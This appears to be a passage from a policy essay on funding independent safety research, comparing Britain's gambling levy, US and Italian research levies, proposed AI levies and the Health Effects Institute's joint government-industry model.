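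Alexander Berger of Coefficient says AI wealth could add yearly giving to American philanthropy comparable to that of four or five Gates Foundations, Stan reports. Funders would have the most to give when investors were most confident in AI companies, and might have to cut grants just after an accident had shown why the research was needed.

Trustees can reduce the problem by selling the shares and buying other assets. Buying shares in a rival AI company would not help much, because evidence against a safeguard that every developer uses could hurt them all. Even an ordinary stock index fund contains a lot of Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. Shares in an unlisted company are also hard to sell, and a donor may forbid an early sale.

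A fund that commissions safety research has another reason to sell on a fixed schedule. Its staff may learn weeks before the public that a safeguard has failed, and selling shares then could be illegal insider trading. If the trustees had agreed in advance to sell a fifth of the original shares every year, nobody would have to choose between protecting the endowment and publishing the result.

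## Compulsory levies

An endowment protects researchers from a donor that changes its mind, but a company still has to choose to give. A statutory levy requires every firm in the industry to pay, so a company can't cut its payment after an unwelcome study or leave its competitors to fund the research.

Anyone designing a levy has to answer three separate questions:

- Who must pay, and on what base? The law might charge firms on their profits, revenue, advertising or number of customers.
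- Who spends the money? It could go to a science agency, a new institute, a charity or a board that the industry runs.
- Who sets the agenda? A minister or legislature may rule some subjects in or out before anyone picks a project.

An industry can be forced to pay a levy and still control how the money is spent. American cattle farmers, for example, must pay a levy for research and advertising, but a board of cattle farmers and beef importers decides how to spend much of it.

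### Britain's gambling levy

In 2020 more than 50 academics called for a compulsory levy on British gambling firms because they thought the voluntary system gave the industry too much influence over spending (Wise 2020, *Gambling*). That June, five of the largest companies had announced £100 million for GambleAware's treatment work, money they had first promised in August 2019.

The levy began in April 2025. Most firms pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is roughly what they take in stakes minus what they pay out in winnings. Yield is not profit, because wages, advertising and taxes still have to come out of it. If an online casino takes £500 million in stakes and pays out £450 million, its yield is £50 million and it owes £550,000, even if it makes a loss. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists these rates:

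| Rate | Who pays it |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | Online casinos, betting and bingo; gambling software firms |
| 0.5% | Casinos and betting shops |
| 0.2% | Bingo halls, adult gaming centres, bookmakers at racecourses and dog tracks |
| 0.1% | Family arcades, pool betting, gaming machine suppliers, and lotteries other than the National Lottery |

Gambling firms must pay the levy before 1 October each year. The UK's *Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* require the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, to revoke the licence of a firm that fails to pay, unless the cause was an administrative error. GambleAware could not revoke the licence of a donor that stopped giving.

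Ministers first proposed 1 per cent for online firms and 0.4 per cent for betting shops, with nothing to pay on yields below £500,000. They raised the rates to bring in £90 million to £100 million a year instead of £84 million, according to Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators*. The final regulations exempt only firms that owe £10 or less. A bookmaker with a yield of £400,000 therefore owes £2,000 a year, instead of nothing under the original plan.

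The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, roughly 0.7 per cent of the industry's yield. That yield was £17.5 billion in 2025/26 (Evans, 2026, *UK gambling yield up 4% to £17.5bn*).

The Gambling Commission collects the money. Half goes to treatment, 30 per cent to prevention and 20 per cent to research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, spends most of the research share, and the Commission keeps a small part for studies that help it regulate. UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* puts the research share at £22.1 million for 2025/26, although a fifth of £120 million is £24 million. Either figure is about six times what GambleAware spent on research in 2024/25.

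In May 2026 UKRI launched a research centre at the University of Glasgow, led by Heather Wardle, with partners at Sheffield, Swansea and King's College London. The centre runs its own research and coordinates 19 partnerships at other universities. UKRI has also paid for 32 quick reviews of existing evidence.

It is too early to judge the findings, but the titles on UKRI's list of projects cover much more than the psychology of gamblers. The projects include reviews of restrictions on gambling marketing and of sports sponsorship, and a map of the evidence on how companies' commercial activities cause harm, as well as familiar subjects such as relapse, treatment and neurodivergence. Because the levy is compulsory, a bookmaker that dislikes the marketing review cannot stop funding later research.

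### The dispute over UKRI's call

On 26 June 2025, UKRI invited bids to run the centre. The original call nearly lost the trust that the levy was supposed to create, because it described partnerships with outside organisations as essential and listed industry among them. Campaigners had spent years trying to separate research from gambling companies, and the public agency now seemed to be inviting them back.

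Three days later UKRI explained that "industry" meant any enterprise that devoted more than 20 per cent of its activity to selling goods or services. A software company could therefore fill the role. The argument continued, and by 19 August UKRI had revised the call seven times, Times Higher Education reported.

In the British Medical Journal's *Doomed to failure* (22 August 2025), experts said that UKRI's policies would not protect research funded by the UK gambling levy from industry influence. They pointed out that the funding call encouraged industry to apply for co-leadership roles, according to Focus Gaming News' *Researchers claim studies funded by new UK gambling levy*. Will Prochaska of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads also objected to the research themes, which he thought the gambling industry could have written.

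UKRI changed the themes of its call between the September 2025 version and the final one. The earlier version already covered structural causes of harm, such as deprivation and commercial pressures, alongside individual risk factors such as trauma and mental illness. The final version put structural causes first and added a theme on operators' practices, including which products carry the greatest risk and why. UKRI had always been willing to consider other topics, but naming this one made it easier to propose a study of how game design keeps people playing.

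*The battle for the gambling levy millions* (2025), a scornful blog post, makes the opposite complaint, that campaigners were trying to impose a single theory on the field. In letters released through a freedom of information request, some academics critical of UKRI called the idea that harm comes from individual vulnerability "discredited". The post counters that decades of research have treated problem gambling as a complex psychological disorder that often occurs alongside others.

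Both sides had a point about agenda control. The levy ended the companies' financial influence over the funder, but others could still lobby it. Lobbying could have narrowed the agenda, but in this case it seems to have widened it, since UKRI kept individual risk factors as a theme when it added operators' practices.

UKRI also tightened its rules on conflicts of interest. By the final version of the call:

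- Gambling firms that pay the levy could not host the centre or receive any of the programme's money.
- UKRI did not expect researchers to take money from those firms while also taking levy money.
- Researchers could not work with industries whose main business harms public health, except briefly and for a specific purpose, such as getting data.
- Each exception needed UKRI's approval in advance, an ethical review and open disclosure, and the company could not fund or co-author the work.

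The blog post calls these rules incoherent because UKRI still described industry partnerships as essential while forbidding most contact with harmful industries. The wording was muddled. In October, UKRI (2025) confirmed that applicants did not need a gambling industry partner. For a later round, with awards due in April 2027, UKRI's *Gambling harms research grants* calls partnerships "important" rather than essential, names gambling as an excluded industry and bans licence holders from co-funding projects. Even in that round, UKRI only expects, rather than requires, researchers not to take gambling money at the same time.

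### Researchers who had taken GambleAware's money

Some academics wanted UKRI to go further and exclude, for at least three years, anyone who had recently taken money from GambleAware or similar bodies. The anthropologist Rebecca Cassidy said a delay of five years was generally good practice in fields where an industry's profits had paid for research on its harms. The psychologist John McAlaney thought such a ban would be excessive because it would rule out nearly every established researcher.

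UKRI sided with McAlaney, saying it would be inappropriate to exclude organisations purely for their past funding because so little other funding had existed. Baroness Twycross, the gambling minister, told a summit in Westminster that she too had received assurances of "robust processes" for handling old ties, according to Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling minister says levy board will prevent conflicts of interest*.

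A ban would have done little to stop researchers from trying to please GambleAware in the hope of future grants, because GambleAware was closing. The better argument for a ban is industrial selection. Any researchers whom GambleAware had favoured would now have the longest publication lists, so they could win the public money as well.

But a ban also selects researchers by their approach. It would have excluded most of the people who knew the subject and given an advantage to those whose work GambleAware had not supported. UKRI could have addressed the problem more precisely by keeping recent grantees off its selection panels or by giving less weight to industry-funded papers. It did require the new centre to train at least five doctoral students, which should gradually bring in researchers with no past industry funding to declare.

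The field is still small. Sam Chamberlain, a psychiatrist at Southampton who spoke about industry funding at the Westminster summit, leads one of the 19 partnerships and three of the 32 reviews. An AI levy would face a similar difficulty with former employees of frontier developers, who often know the most about how the models behave.

### Levies in Italy and the United States

Other countries have combined compulsory payment with very different arrangements for spending the money:

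| Levy | Who pays, and on what | Who spends it | Who sets the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian drug-promotion charge | Drug companies, on what they spend promoting drugs to doctors | The Italian Medicines Agency | The agency |
| US health insurance fee | Insurers, and employers that insure their own staff, for each person covered | The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute | The institute's board, within limits that Congress set |
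| US beef "checkoff" | People who sell cattle, for each animal | A board of producers and importers, and state beef councils | The same bodies, with government oversight |

Under a 2003 law, Italy charges drug companies 5 per cent of what they spend on promotion aimed at doctors. Part of the money pays for drugs for patients with rare diseases, and part pays for research that companies have little reason to fund, such as direct comparisons between rival drugs.

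One of these trials, TAILOR, compared erlotinib, a newer lung cancer drug, with docetaxel, an older chemotherapy. The patients had already had one course of treatment, and their tumours lacked the mutation that makes erlotinib work best. Those who took docetaxel lived for a median of 8.2 months, against 5.4 months for those on erlotinib. The trial was fairly small, with about 220 patients, but a result like this might lead a company to stop donating to a voluntary fund, whereas in Italy the companies still had to pay.

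The Italian programme's weakness was that the agency spent the money irregularly. It ran regular competitions in its early years but later let several years pass between them. Although a drug company cannot veto a trial under this system, the agency can leave trials unfunded by not holding a competition.

An American fee on health insurance plans helps fund the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which compares medical treatments. Congress created the institute in the 2010 health care law and also funds it from general taxation. The fee began at $1 a year for each insured person and rose to $3.47 for plan years ending between October 2024 and September 2025.

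Insurers benefit from knowing which treatments work, so they have less of a conflict of interest than gambling firms. The companies whose drugs the institute tests mostly pay nothing towards it. Drug and device makers have three seats on its board, and insurers and employers have another three, but these six seats are well short of a majority.

The institute has paid for research with little commercial appeal, including a trial in which about 15,000 heart patients took either a low or a high dose of aspirin. The two doses worked about equally well. But before the institute made its first grant, Congress restricted how it could use its findings on cost, a highly contentious subject in medicine. The institute may not set a price for a year of healthy life and use it to decide which treatments to recommend.

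Congress also gave the fee an expiry date. The fee ran out in 2019, and Congress renewed it that December for another ten years. An institute that needs a vote every decade to keep its funding has some reason to avoid upsetting legislators, much as Drinkaware has a reason to avoid upsetting brewers.

The beef checkoff leaves much more control with the industry. Since the 1980s anyone who sells cattle has had to pay $1 per animal, and the money goes to advertising, education and research. The agriculture secretary appoints the national board from industry organisations' nominees. A study partly funded by the checkoff found that people could lower their cholesterol on a heart-healthy diet that included lean beef. The finding may well be correct, but the board had no obvious reason to fund a study of whether people would do better with less beef.

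A similar American levy on eggs led to more serious trouble. Emails published in 2015 showed that the American Egg Board had worked against a start-up that sold egg-free mayonnaise. Although egg producers had to pay the levy, their board could still use its position against a competitor.

Checkoffs are hard to abolish because many of the firms that pay them support them. Cattle producers approved theirs in a 1988 referendum, and it survived a Supreme Court challenge in 2005. A levy that pays for research the industry dislikes will have less support from the firms that pay it. For AI, the closest equivalent to a checkoff would be a law that made developers pay into the AI Safety Fund and let their own trade body award the grants.

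### The European Union's fee on large platforms

The European Union already makes big technology companies pay for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU owe the European Commission a yearly fee. The Commission estimates its costs and divides them among the companies, largely by number of users. It cannot charge any company more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income.

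Under the cap, loss-making companies pay nothing. Suppose three platforms of equal size would each owe €10 million, but one makes a loss. The other two must then pay €15 million each, if their own caps allow it. Meta complained that companies in its position were paying for platforms that needed just as much supervision.

Meta and TikTok sued over their 2023 fees, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them. The court found that the Commission should have first adopted its method for counting users as a general rule, rather than setting it out in the decisions addressed to each company. It kept the fees in force for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

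The judges did not object to charging the companies, so the case is a useful precedent for an AI levy. It also shows that the whole formula should be in the right law before the first bill is sent. It is not a precedent for funding independent research, because the Commission spends the fee on its own work as a regulator.

### Proposals for AI

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes the most detailed compulsory scheme. The government would insure developers against disasters too large for any company to pay for. In return, developers would have to pay a fee for each training run above a certain computing threshold. The fee would depend on the risk, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers.

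Trout recommends spending some of the fees on safety research through a formula called quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government tops up their contributions. The formula takes the square root of each contribution to a project, adds the roots and squares the sum to get the project's total funding. If one company gives $1 million, the government adds nothing. If four companies give $250,000 each, the square roots are 500 each and add up to 2,000, so the project gets $4 million, of which the government pays $3 million.

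This is a clever way to fund research that several companies want but none wants to pay for alone, but it works poorly for research they would all rather avoid, because a project with no contributions gets nothing. Trout argues that the government would still set the agenda, since developers would learn from its survey questions which risks they must reduce to lower their fees. That would encourage research on reducing known risks. But developers would have good reason not to support a study likely to show that a risk is worse than experts think, because it could raise everybody's fees.

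Other proposals for compulsory payments are much less developed. *Data Taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes taxing the data that companies use for training, mainly to slow progress towards more general AI, and suggests safety research as one use for the money. Another post there, *Reducing profit motivations in AI development*, proposes new taxes on companies to fund non-profit safety research directly. Pearce (2026), in *The idiot’s case for taxing AI to subsidize human journalists and scientists*, proposes a broader group of recipients.

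The tax plans with more political support are meant for other purposes, and research would be a small expense next to any of them. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill in the US Congress to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and spend the money on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half the stock of the biggest AI companies for a public wealth fund, according to *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a tax on AI companies could help pay for a basic income.

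Three further proposals for supporting safety research would rely mainly on the companies' cooperation. In the best known, *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025) proposes that AI companies commit 3 to 5 per cent of their annual research budgets to independent safety science. For Meta, this would have been $1.3 billion to $2.2 billion in 2024.

The percentage comes from the Human Genome Project, whose leaders set aside a similar share from 1990 for research on ethical, legal and social questions. This was voluntary at first, but in 1993 Congress required the US National Institutes of Health to spend at least 5 per cent of its genome project budget on such research. A voluntary percentage can thus become law, although this was easier for the genome project because its money was already public.

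Matias and Epps use "grantwashing" to mean giving small sums to research that cannot succeed because the company withholds the necessary information and resources. They were criticizing OpenAI's offer of up to $2 million for studies of AI, safety and well-being. The grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000. The median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, so OpenAI's whole offer would have paid for about three grants of that size.

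Matias and Epps go too far in claiming that small grants inevitably produce inconclusive results, since $50,000 can pay for a useful pilot study or a good test of a chatbot's answers. They are more persuasive about data. OpenAI holds records of how people in distress use ChatGPT, and no grant can replace those. They also report from their own research that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists who take its money, so taking a company's grant can limit a researcher's evidence as well as hurt their credibility.

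*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that developers commit a quarter of their computing power to safety once models reach a stated level of ability, with government pressure as a fallback. The developers would presumably do much of this work themselves, so it would not be arm's-length funding. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes a 25 per cent tax credit for frontier developers' own research on security and responsible development. This is the reverse of a levy, since taxpayers would share the cost of the research, and the companies would keep control of it.

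### What an AI levy could raise

If a government copied the British gambling levy and charged AI companies 1.1 per cent of revenue, it would raise $1.1 billion a year on $100 billion of covered revenue. A 20 per cent share for research would be $220 million, about 18 times the AI Safety Fund's total of $12 million.

A levy's base matters more than its rate. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still unprofitable in October 2026 and therefore paid no federal corporate income tax. A levy on overall profit would raise nothing from a company with $100 billion of revenue and $110 billion of costs. A levy on revenue avoids this problem but misses models that a company keeps for its own use. Trout's fee on training runs would cover those models, but officials would need to know about every large run.

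A levy is also easier to run in gambling than it would be in AI. Every British gambling operator already needs a licence, so the Gambling Commission knows who must pay and what kind of business each one runs, and it can revoke the licence of an operator that doesn't pay. AI companies have no equivalent licence. A levy on them would need its own definitions, for example to decide how much of Google's revenue comes from AI, and fines large enough to deter non-payment.

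### Objections

Companies might pass the levy on to customers. At 1.1 per cent, this would add 22 cents to a $20 monthly subscription, which seems a modest price for better evidence about the product. It would not give companies more say over the research, so it would not affect independence. A much larger levy would need a stronger justification, as would one that did not exempt small firms, judging by the independent bookmakers' complaints.

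Firms might also move abroad. A levy on sales to local customers largely prevents this, since an online casino in Gibraltar still needs a British licence to serve people in Britain. A levy on training is easier to avoid, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Neither levy works well for models that people download for free from a foreign developer, although a government could still spend levy money on studying those models.

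A more serious threat is that treasuries will divert the money. Most American states spent the bulk of their tobacco settlement money on things other than reducing smoking. British law is stricter, since the Gambling Act confines the levy to gambling harm and the regulator's own aims. In December 2025 the minister Ian Murray promised Parliament that the money would be ringfenced, but said the government would keep reviewing how much the levy raised and how it divided the proceeds (Murray 2025, repeating a statement by Twycross). The regulations set the rates but not the 20 per cent research share, so a government that wanted less research could shift money to treatment, which few people would oppose.

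Parliament could prevent this by writing the research share into law. It could also let the research body save part of its income, as the American Legacy Foundation did, so that a bad budget year or an angry minister would not end long studies.

The hardest objection is that the state has its own financial interest in gambling. Britain's tax on online gaming brought in £590 million in July 2026 (Tupikova, 2026, *Remote Gaming Duty Receipts Doubled to £590m in July*). Operators usually pay quarterly, so the figure probably covers about three months, but it is still almost five times what the levy raised in a year. A finding that led people to gamble much less would cost the Treasury a lot of money.

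Governments hope AI will bring economic growth and military advantage as well as tax revenue, and a research agency may share the goal of national leadership in AI, as the US National Science Foundation does. UKRI has at least funded reviews of restrictions on gambling marketing, even though the Treasury collects tax from gambling. An AI research body could protect its independence with fixed terms for its board, grants that last several years and a published list of the topics it turned down.

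A fixed percentage also ties the research budget to the industry's success. If British gambling shrank by half, so would the levy, and UKRI would have about £11 million a year for research instead of £22 million. Individual researchers probably won't soften a paper to protect such a distant source of income. The heads of a research centre might worry more about losing it, and Parliament could reassure them by fixing the budget in pounds and adjusting the levy rate each year to raise that amount.

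## Joint government and industry institutes

A levy takes money out of companies' control but leaves the government in charge of it, and governments often want the industry to prosper. Government and industry share the cost of a joint research institute, and each has a reason to watch the other.

The design depends on two funders with opposed interests, neither of which can steer the research alone. A car maker would prefer to find that exhaust is harmless, while a pollution regulator would prefer evidence that supports its existing rules. If the institute starts to favour one of them, the other will probably notice and object. Five AI developers paying into a pooled fund would not check each other like this, because they would all dislike the same studies.

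Equal payments are not enough to create balance between government and industry. If each side provides $5 million a year and the companies withdraw over an unwelcome result, the institute loses half its budget. A regulator with the power to demand evidence of safety can give the companies a reason to stay, because if they left they would have to produce that evidence themselves, and the regulator might not believe it. Without such a regulator, the institute depends on voluntary contributions from both sides.

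### How the Health Effects Institute began

In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and carmakers fought over emission limits, and each side distrusted the other's science. Daniel Greenbaum, a later president of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), called this "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding (Greenbaum 2022, in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*).

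According to *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000), the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that it found to threaten public health. They also required manufacturers to prove that their products posed no such threat. This placed a heavy burden on the companies but did little to help the EPA, which had no more reason than before to trust research that the companies paid for.

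Charles Powers, a vice president at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran the EPA's office for vehicle pollution, thought an independent institute would serve both the agency and the industry better. They took the idea to the heads of the big car companies. The Health Effects Institute (HEI) opened in 1980 with about $3 million each from the EPA and the car industry. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, and the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs joined him on the board.

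Famous names are weak evidence that a research body is independent, as the tobacco companies' research council showed. The pressure that led car companies to support the Health Effects Institute (HEI) was more unusual. They only had to prefer the institute to the alternative, which was proving their cars safe to a regulator that did not believe them.

### How it runs a study

HEI's funders have a formal say in appointments only to its board. The EPA's administrator and the companies must both agree to the board's members, who cannot be current employees of a sponsor, according to Greenbaum (2012), in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*. Neither side can therefore appoint a member alone, whereas at Berkeley BP had half the board's seats to itself. Because each side can veto candidates, HEI's process probably favours moderate, well-established people over outspoken critics of either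 side.

The board appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. Research then goes through these steps:

1. Every five years HEI writes a research plan, after asking the EPA, the companies and others what they need to know.
2. The Research Committee issues calls for proposals based on the plan. Outside experts review the proposals, the committee picks the winners, and the board gives final approval.
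3. HEI signs a contract with the researchers that defines the work, and it audits the work as it proceeds.
4. The researchers send HEI a full report of every analysis, whatever they found.
5. A separate Review Committee examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
6. HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, free of charge.

The Health Effects Institute seems to award funding through real competition. One recent call drew 45 letters of intent, from which the institute invited ten full proposals and funded five.

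Having two committees matters because scientists who choose a study and oversee it for years have a stake in its looking good. At least two statisticians take part in each review, and HEI's contracts give it access to all the underlying data. The rule on full reports guards against selective publication, since researchers can publish in journals but must also report results that journal editors would not find exciting.

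These contracts give HEI more control over researchers than an ordinary grant would. A professor who wants to follow a surprising result in a new direction may have to negotiate. This limits her freedom, but the people she negotiates with do not work for either funder.

HEI publishes science meant for regulators but takes no position on what they should do with it. Greenbaum said the board worried that if HEI backed a policy, people would read its later findings as a defence of that policy.

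Most of this description comes from HEI itself, and Greenbaum had an interest in making it sound good. But the steps are specific enough for an outsider to check many of them, and HEI has been through one dispute in which its sponsors badly wanted different answers.

### The Six Cities reanalysis

The dispute concerned fine particles, specks of soot and other pollution small enough to travel deep into the lungs. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years, starting in the mid-1970s. After the researchers accounted for smoking and other individual risks, the death rate in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, was 26 per cent higher than in the cleanest, Portage, Wisconsin. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 8 to 47 per cent, according to *Particulate Matter Air Pollution*.

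According to Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel*, a second study used American Cancer Society data on 552,138 adults between 1982 and 1989. It found that death rates differed by 17 per cent between the most and least polluted places.

In 1997 the EPA relied on these two studies when it set limits on fine particles. It estimated that partly meeting the limits would cost $6.3 billion a year and bring benefits worth $69 billion to $144 billion. In a hostile account, *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards, Lung Disease and Mortality*, Arnett (2010) puts the cost at $70 billion a year or more and the health benefit at zero.

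The American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups attacked the studies, and some scientists told Congress that other pollutants might explain the deaths. The researchers refused to give the raw data to industry lawyers, which looked bad, but they had a good reason: they had promised their participants confidentiality. The EPA negotiated a compromise in which HEI would receive the data, according to Truckinginfo's *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA*. DieselNet reports that the EPA, Congress and industry all asked HEI to reanalyze the data.

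HEI was useful here because environmental groups would have dismissed a result from analysts hired by the oil companies, and the companies would have dismissed anything the EPA did alone.

A team led by the Canadian statistician Daniel Krewski worked in two stages, which *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* calls replication and sensitivity analysis. The team first audited a sample of the original data and recalculated the published results. They found that the Harvard researchers had missed 14 deaths and 928 person-years of observation (one person-year is one participant followed for one year). This was less than 1 per cent of the total, and the team still reproduced nearly all the original figures, including the 26 per cent.

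In the second stage, the team tried other statistical models to see whether the link would disappear under different assumptions. Polluted cities might be poorer, for example, so the team tested education, income, poverty and unemployment in the cancer society data. These factors did not explain the link, according to *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment*. The results of both studies largely held up.

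Two of the findings were new. Pollution seemed to do less harm to better-educated people, and deaths were also associated with sulphur dioxide, a gas that comes largely from burning coal and oil. The sulphur dioxide result gave the critics some support, because it left room for doubt about how much of the harm came from the particles themselves. A team that only wanted to defend the EPA's rule might have given that result less emphasis.

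The reanalysis, which HEI published in 2000, strengthened the EPA's case but did not end the dispute. A decade later, Arnett was still rejecting the two studies, arguing that increases of 26 and 17 per cent were too weak to prove anything. Opponents also kept calling the Harvard work "secret science", as Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* recounts. In January 2021 the EPA, which had helped to arrange the reanalysis, adopted a rule giving less weight to studies whose raw data were not public, but a court threw it out within weeks.

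Still, after 2000 it was much harder to claim that the researchers had invented their data or miscalculated. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, Laden and colleagues, 2012) also supported their findings. It followed the six cities to 2009 and found 14 per cent higher mortality for every extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. The first study's 26 per cent works out at roughly 13 per cent for every 10 micrograms, because Steubenville and Portage had originally differed by about 19.

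### Findings that sponsors did not want

Car companies provide a large part of HEI's funding, so its work on traffic is a good place to look for bias in their favor. In 2010 an HEI panel reviewed the evidence and found strong support for the view that traffic pollution worsens children's asthma, according to the Health Effects Institute's 2025 annual report. HEI then funded three teams to study people exposed to low levels of pollution, covering 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. Deaths rose with pollution even where the air was cleaner than the rules required, a finding unwelcome to manufacturers facing tighter rules.

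HEI now also studies oil and gas drilling, with money from ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton as well as the EPA. One of its 2025 reports found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around the study sites. Another, whose finding was easier for the companies to accept, suggested that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps limit harmful exposure.

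Some results have been awkward for the regulator instead. When HEI released the reanalysis, it also published a study of the 90 largest American cities, which linked daily changes in particle levels to daily deaths. Two years later the researchers found that they had overstated the effect, and HEI announced the error. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that each rise of 10 micrograms increased deaths by about 0.2 per cent rather than 0.4 per cent, and that industry groups would probably use the correction against the EPA's standards.

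This record of publishing unwelcome findings is better evidence of HEI's independence than anything in its rules. However, outsiders cannot see which questions the sponsors persuaded it not to study.

### Slowness, caution and the sponsors' questions

Early reviewers praised HEI's research but wanted more of it to be useful to regulators. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) found that HEI had finished only four of its 49 projects after about six years, although it expected to report on 28 more within months. Officials at the EPA and the companies considered the work credible and objective. The EPA rated at least 44 per cent of it as highly relevant to current regulatory and policy issues.

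In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences was more critical. It judged HEI's research very good but lacking in relevance and timeliness, and told HEI to improve its relations with its sponsors. GAO had also wanted more open dialogue with the EPA. This is nearly the opposite of the usual advice on conflicts of interest. HEI had kept its distance from the people who needed its findings, which made some of its work less useful to them.

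Guston and colleagues write that HEI responded by widening its board and mission and by reanalyzing other people's data. Its five-year plans also give the sponsors a regular chance to say what they need. The sponsors renew their funding on the same cycle, so HEI asks them what to study at about the time it needs their money. Consulting them is probably the right tradeoff for a regulator facing a deadline, but it gives both funders some control over HEI's agenda.

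The charter narrows the agenda further by setting HEI up to study the health effects of "emissions from motor vehicles" (quoted in Watson, *Project History and Organization*). Nobody asked HEI to find out whether car companies were obeying the law. Its research has since expanded well beyond vehicles, but it still studies pollution rather than the conduct of polluters.

HEI can also be very cautious. In 1999, one of its panels decided that studies of railway workers were not good enough to calculate how much cancer diesel exhaust causes. In 2015, another panel accepted newer studies of miners and lorry drivers. The first panel may well have been right about the evidence, but regulators waited 16 years for a different answer, and delay usually benefits engine makers.

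Industry sponsorship without government money was not obviously better. An industry-sponsored team reanalysed the same study of miners and admitted in *Reanalysis of the DEMS Nested Case-Control Study of Lung Cancer* that people might suspect the sponsors of influencing the work. HEI's panel faced less of that suspicion because the EPA also funded it.

### Who pays for it now

HEI says it "typically" receives balanced funding, a careful word on the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* page. The Health Effects Institute's annual report gives these figures for its income, in years ending in June:

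| Source of income | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for research on air pollution and health | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Everything else | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Total | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |

HEI's core grant income from the EPA fell by almost half, but its income from the agency's energy contracts more than doubled, so the EPA's total funding rose from $6.7 million to $7.4 million. The EPA was paying for different work under a different kind of agreement. American agencies generally use grants to support other people's research and contracts to buy something they want, and they can end a contract whenever they choose. According to HEI Energy's *Sponsors*, however, HEI keeps its sponsors out of choosing and reviewing the energy studies.

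The figures don't show whether the core programme is still balanced, because the industry line does not separate car companies from oil companies, and some of the money probably paid for the energy work. If all the industry money went to the core programme, companies would have outspent the EPA there by more than two to one in 2025.

The drop in the core grant could also be a matter of timing, since one five-year grant may have been running out. A federal audit listing confirms the drop, showing that HEI spent $4.3 million under an EPA research programme in 2024 (ProcurementExpress' *Audit 329329* (2024)) and $1.9 million in 2025 (ProcurementExpress' *Audit 379806* (2026)). In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI a new grant worth $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks government awards. That averages $3 million a year, more than HEI received in 2025 and less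 than in 2024. Each side paid the same amount in 1980, when $3 million bought nearly four times as much.

The new grant comes from the EPA's air office, whereas the old one came through its research office, which the Trump administration has been dismantling. Hill Heat's *Budget Hearing* (2026) reports that the administration wants to cut research by another $235 million in 2027 and keep only what the law requires. For 2026, the administration proposed cutting the EPA's budget by 55 per cent, but Congress rescued much of it (Inside Climate News' *EPA Funding Salvaged in US Congress Spending Bill*). HEI therefore nominally has core funding until 2030, but from an agency whose budget is in dispute every year.

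It could not last long without that money. Its net assets fell from $10.6 million in mid-2023 to $5.9 million two years later. Donors have restricted the use of most of that, and the remaining $2.1 million would cover about seven weeks of spending.

A change in the EPA's aims could upset the balance between government and industry at HEI as much as a cut in the agency's contribution. The EPA filed the new grant under three goals: clean air, restoring "American energy dominance", and "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs". Nothing suggests that this has changed HEI's research, but a regulator that wants what the car companies want does little to offset their influence, however much it pays.

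### The German carmakers' institute

In 2007, the German car makers Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW and the parts maker Bosch also founded a research body, but without a government partner. The European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector, known by its German initials as EUGT, had an advisory board of university scientists. Bosch left in 2013, and the car makers closed the group in 2017.

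In January 2018 the *New York Times* revealed that EUGT had paid for a 2014 experiment in which scientists at the Lovelace laboratory in New Mexico put ten monkeys in airtight chambers to breathe diluted exhaust from a diesel Volkswagen Beetle. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified diesel exhaust as a cause of cancer in 2012, and the companies hoped to show that modern diesels were much cleaner than old ones.

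The experiment was worthless because the Beetle was one of the millions of cars that Volkswagen had fitted with software to cheat on emissions tests, so it ran cleaner in a laboratory than on the road. The scientist in charge later said that he had not known about the software. The results never appeared in a journal.

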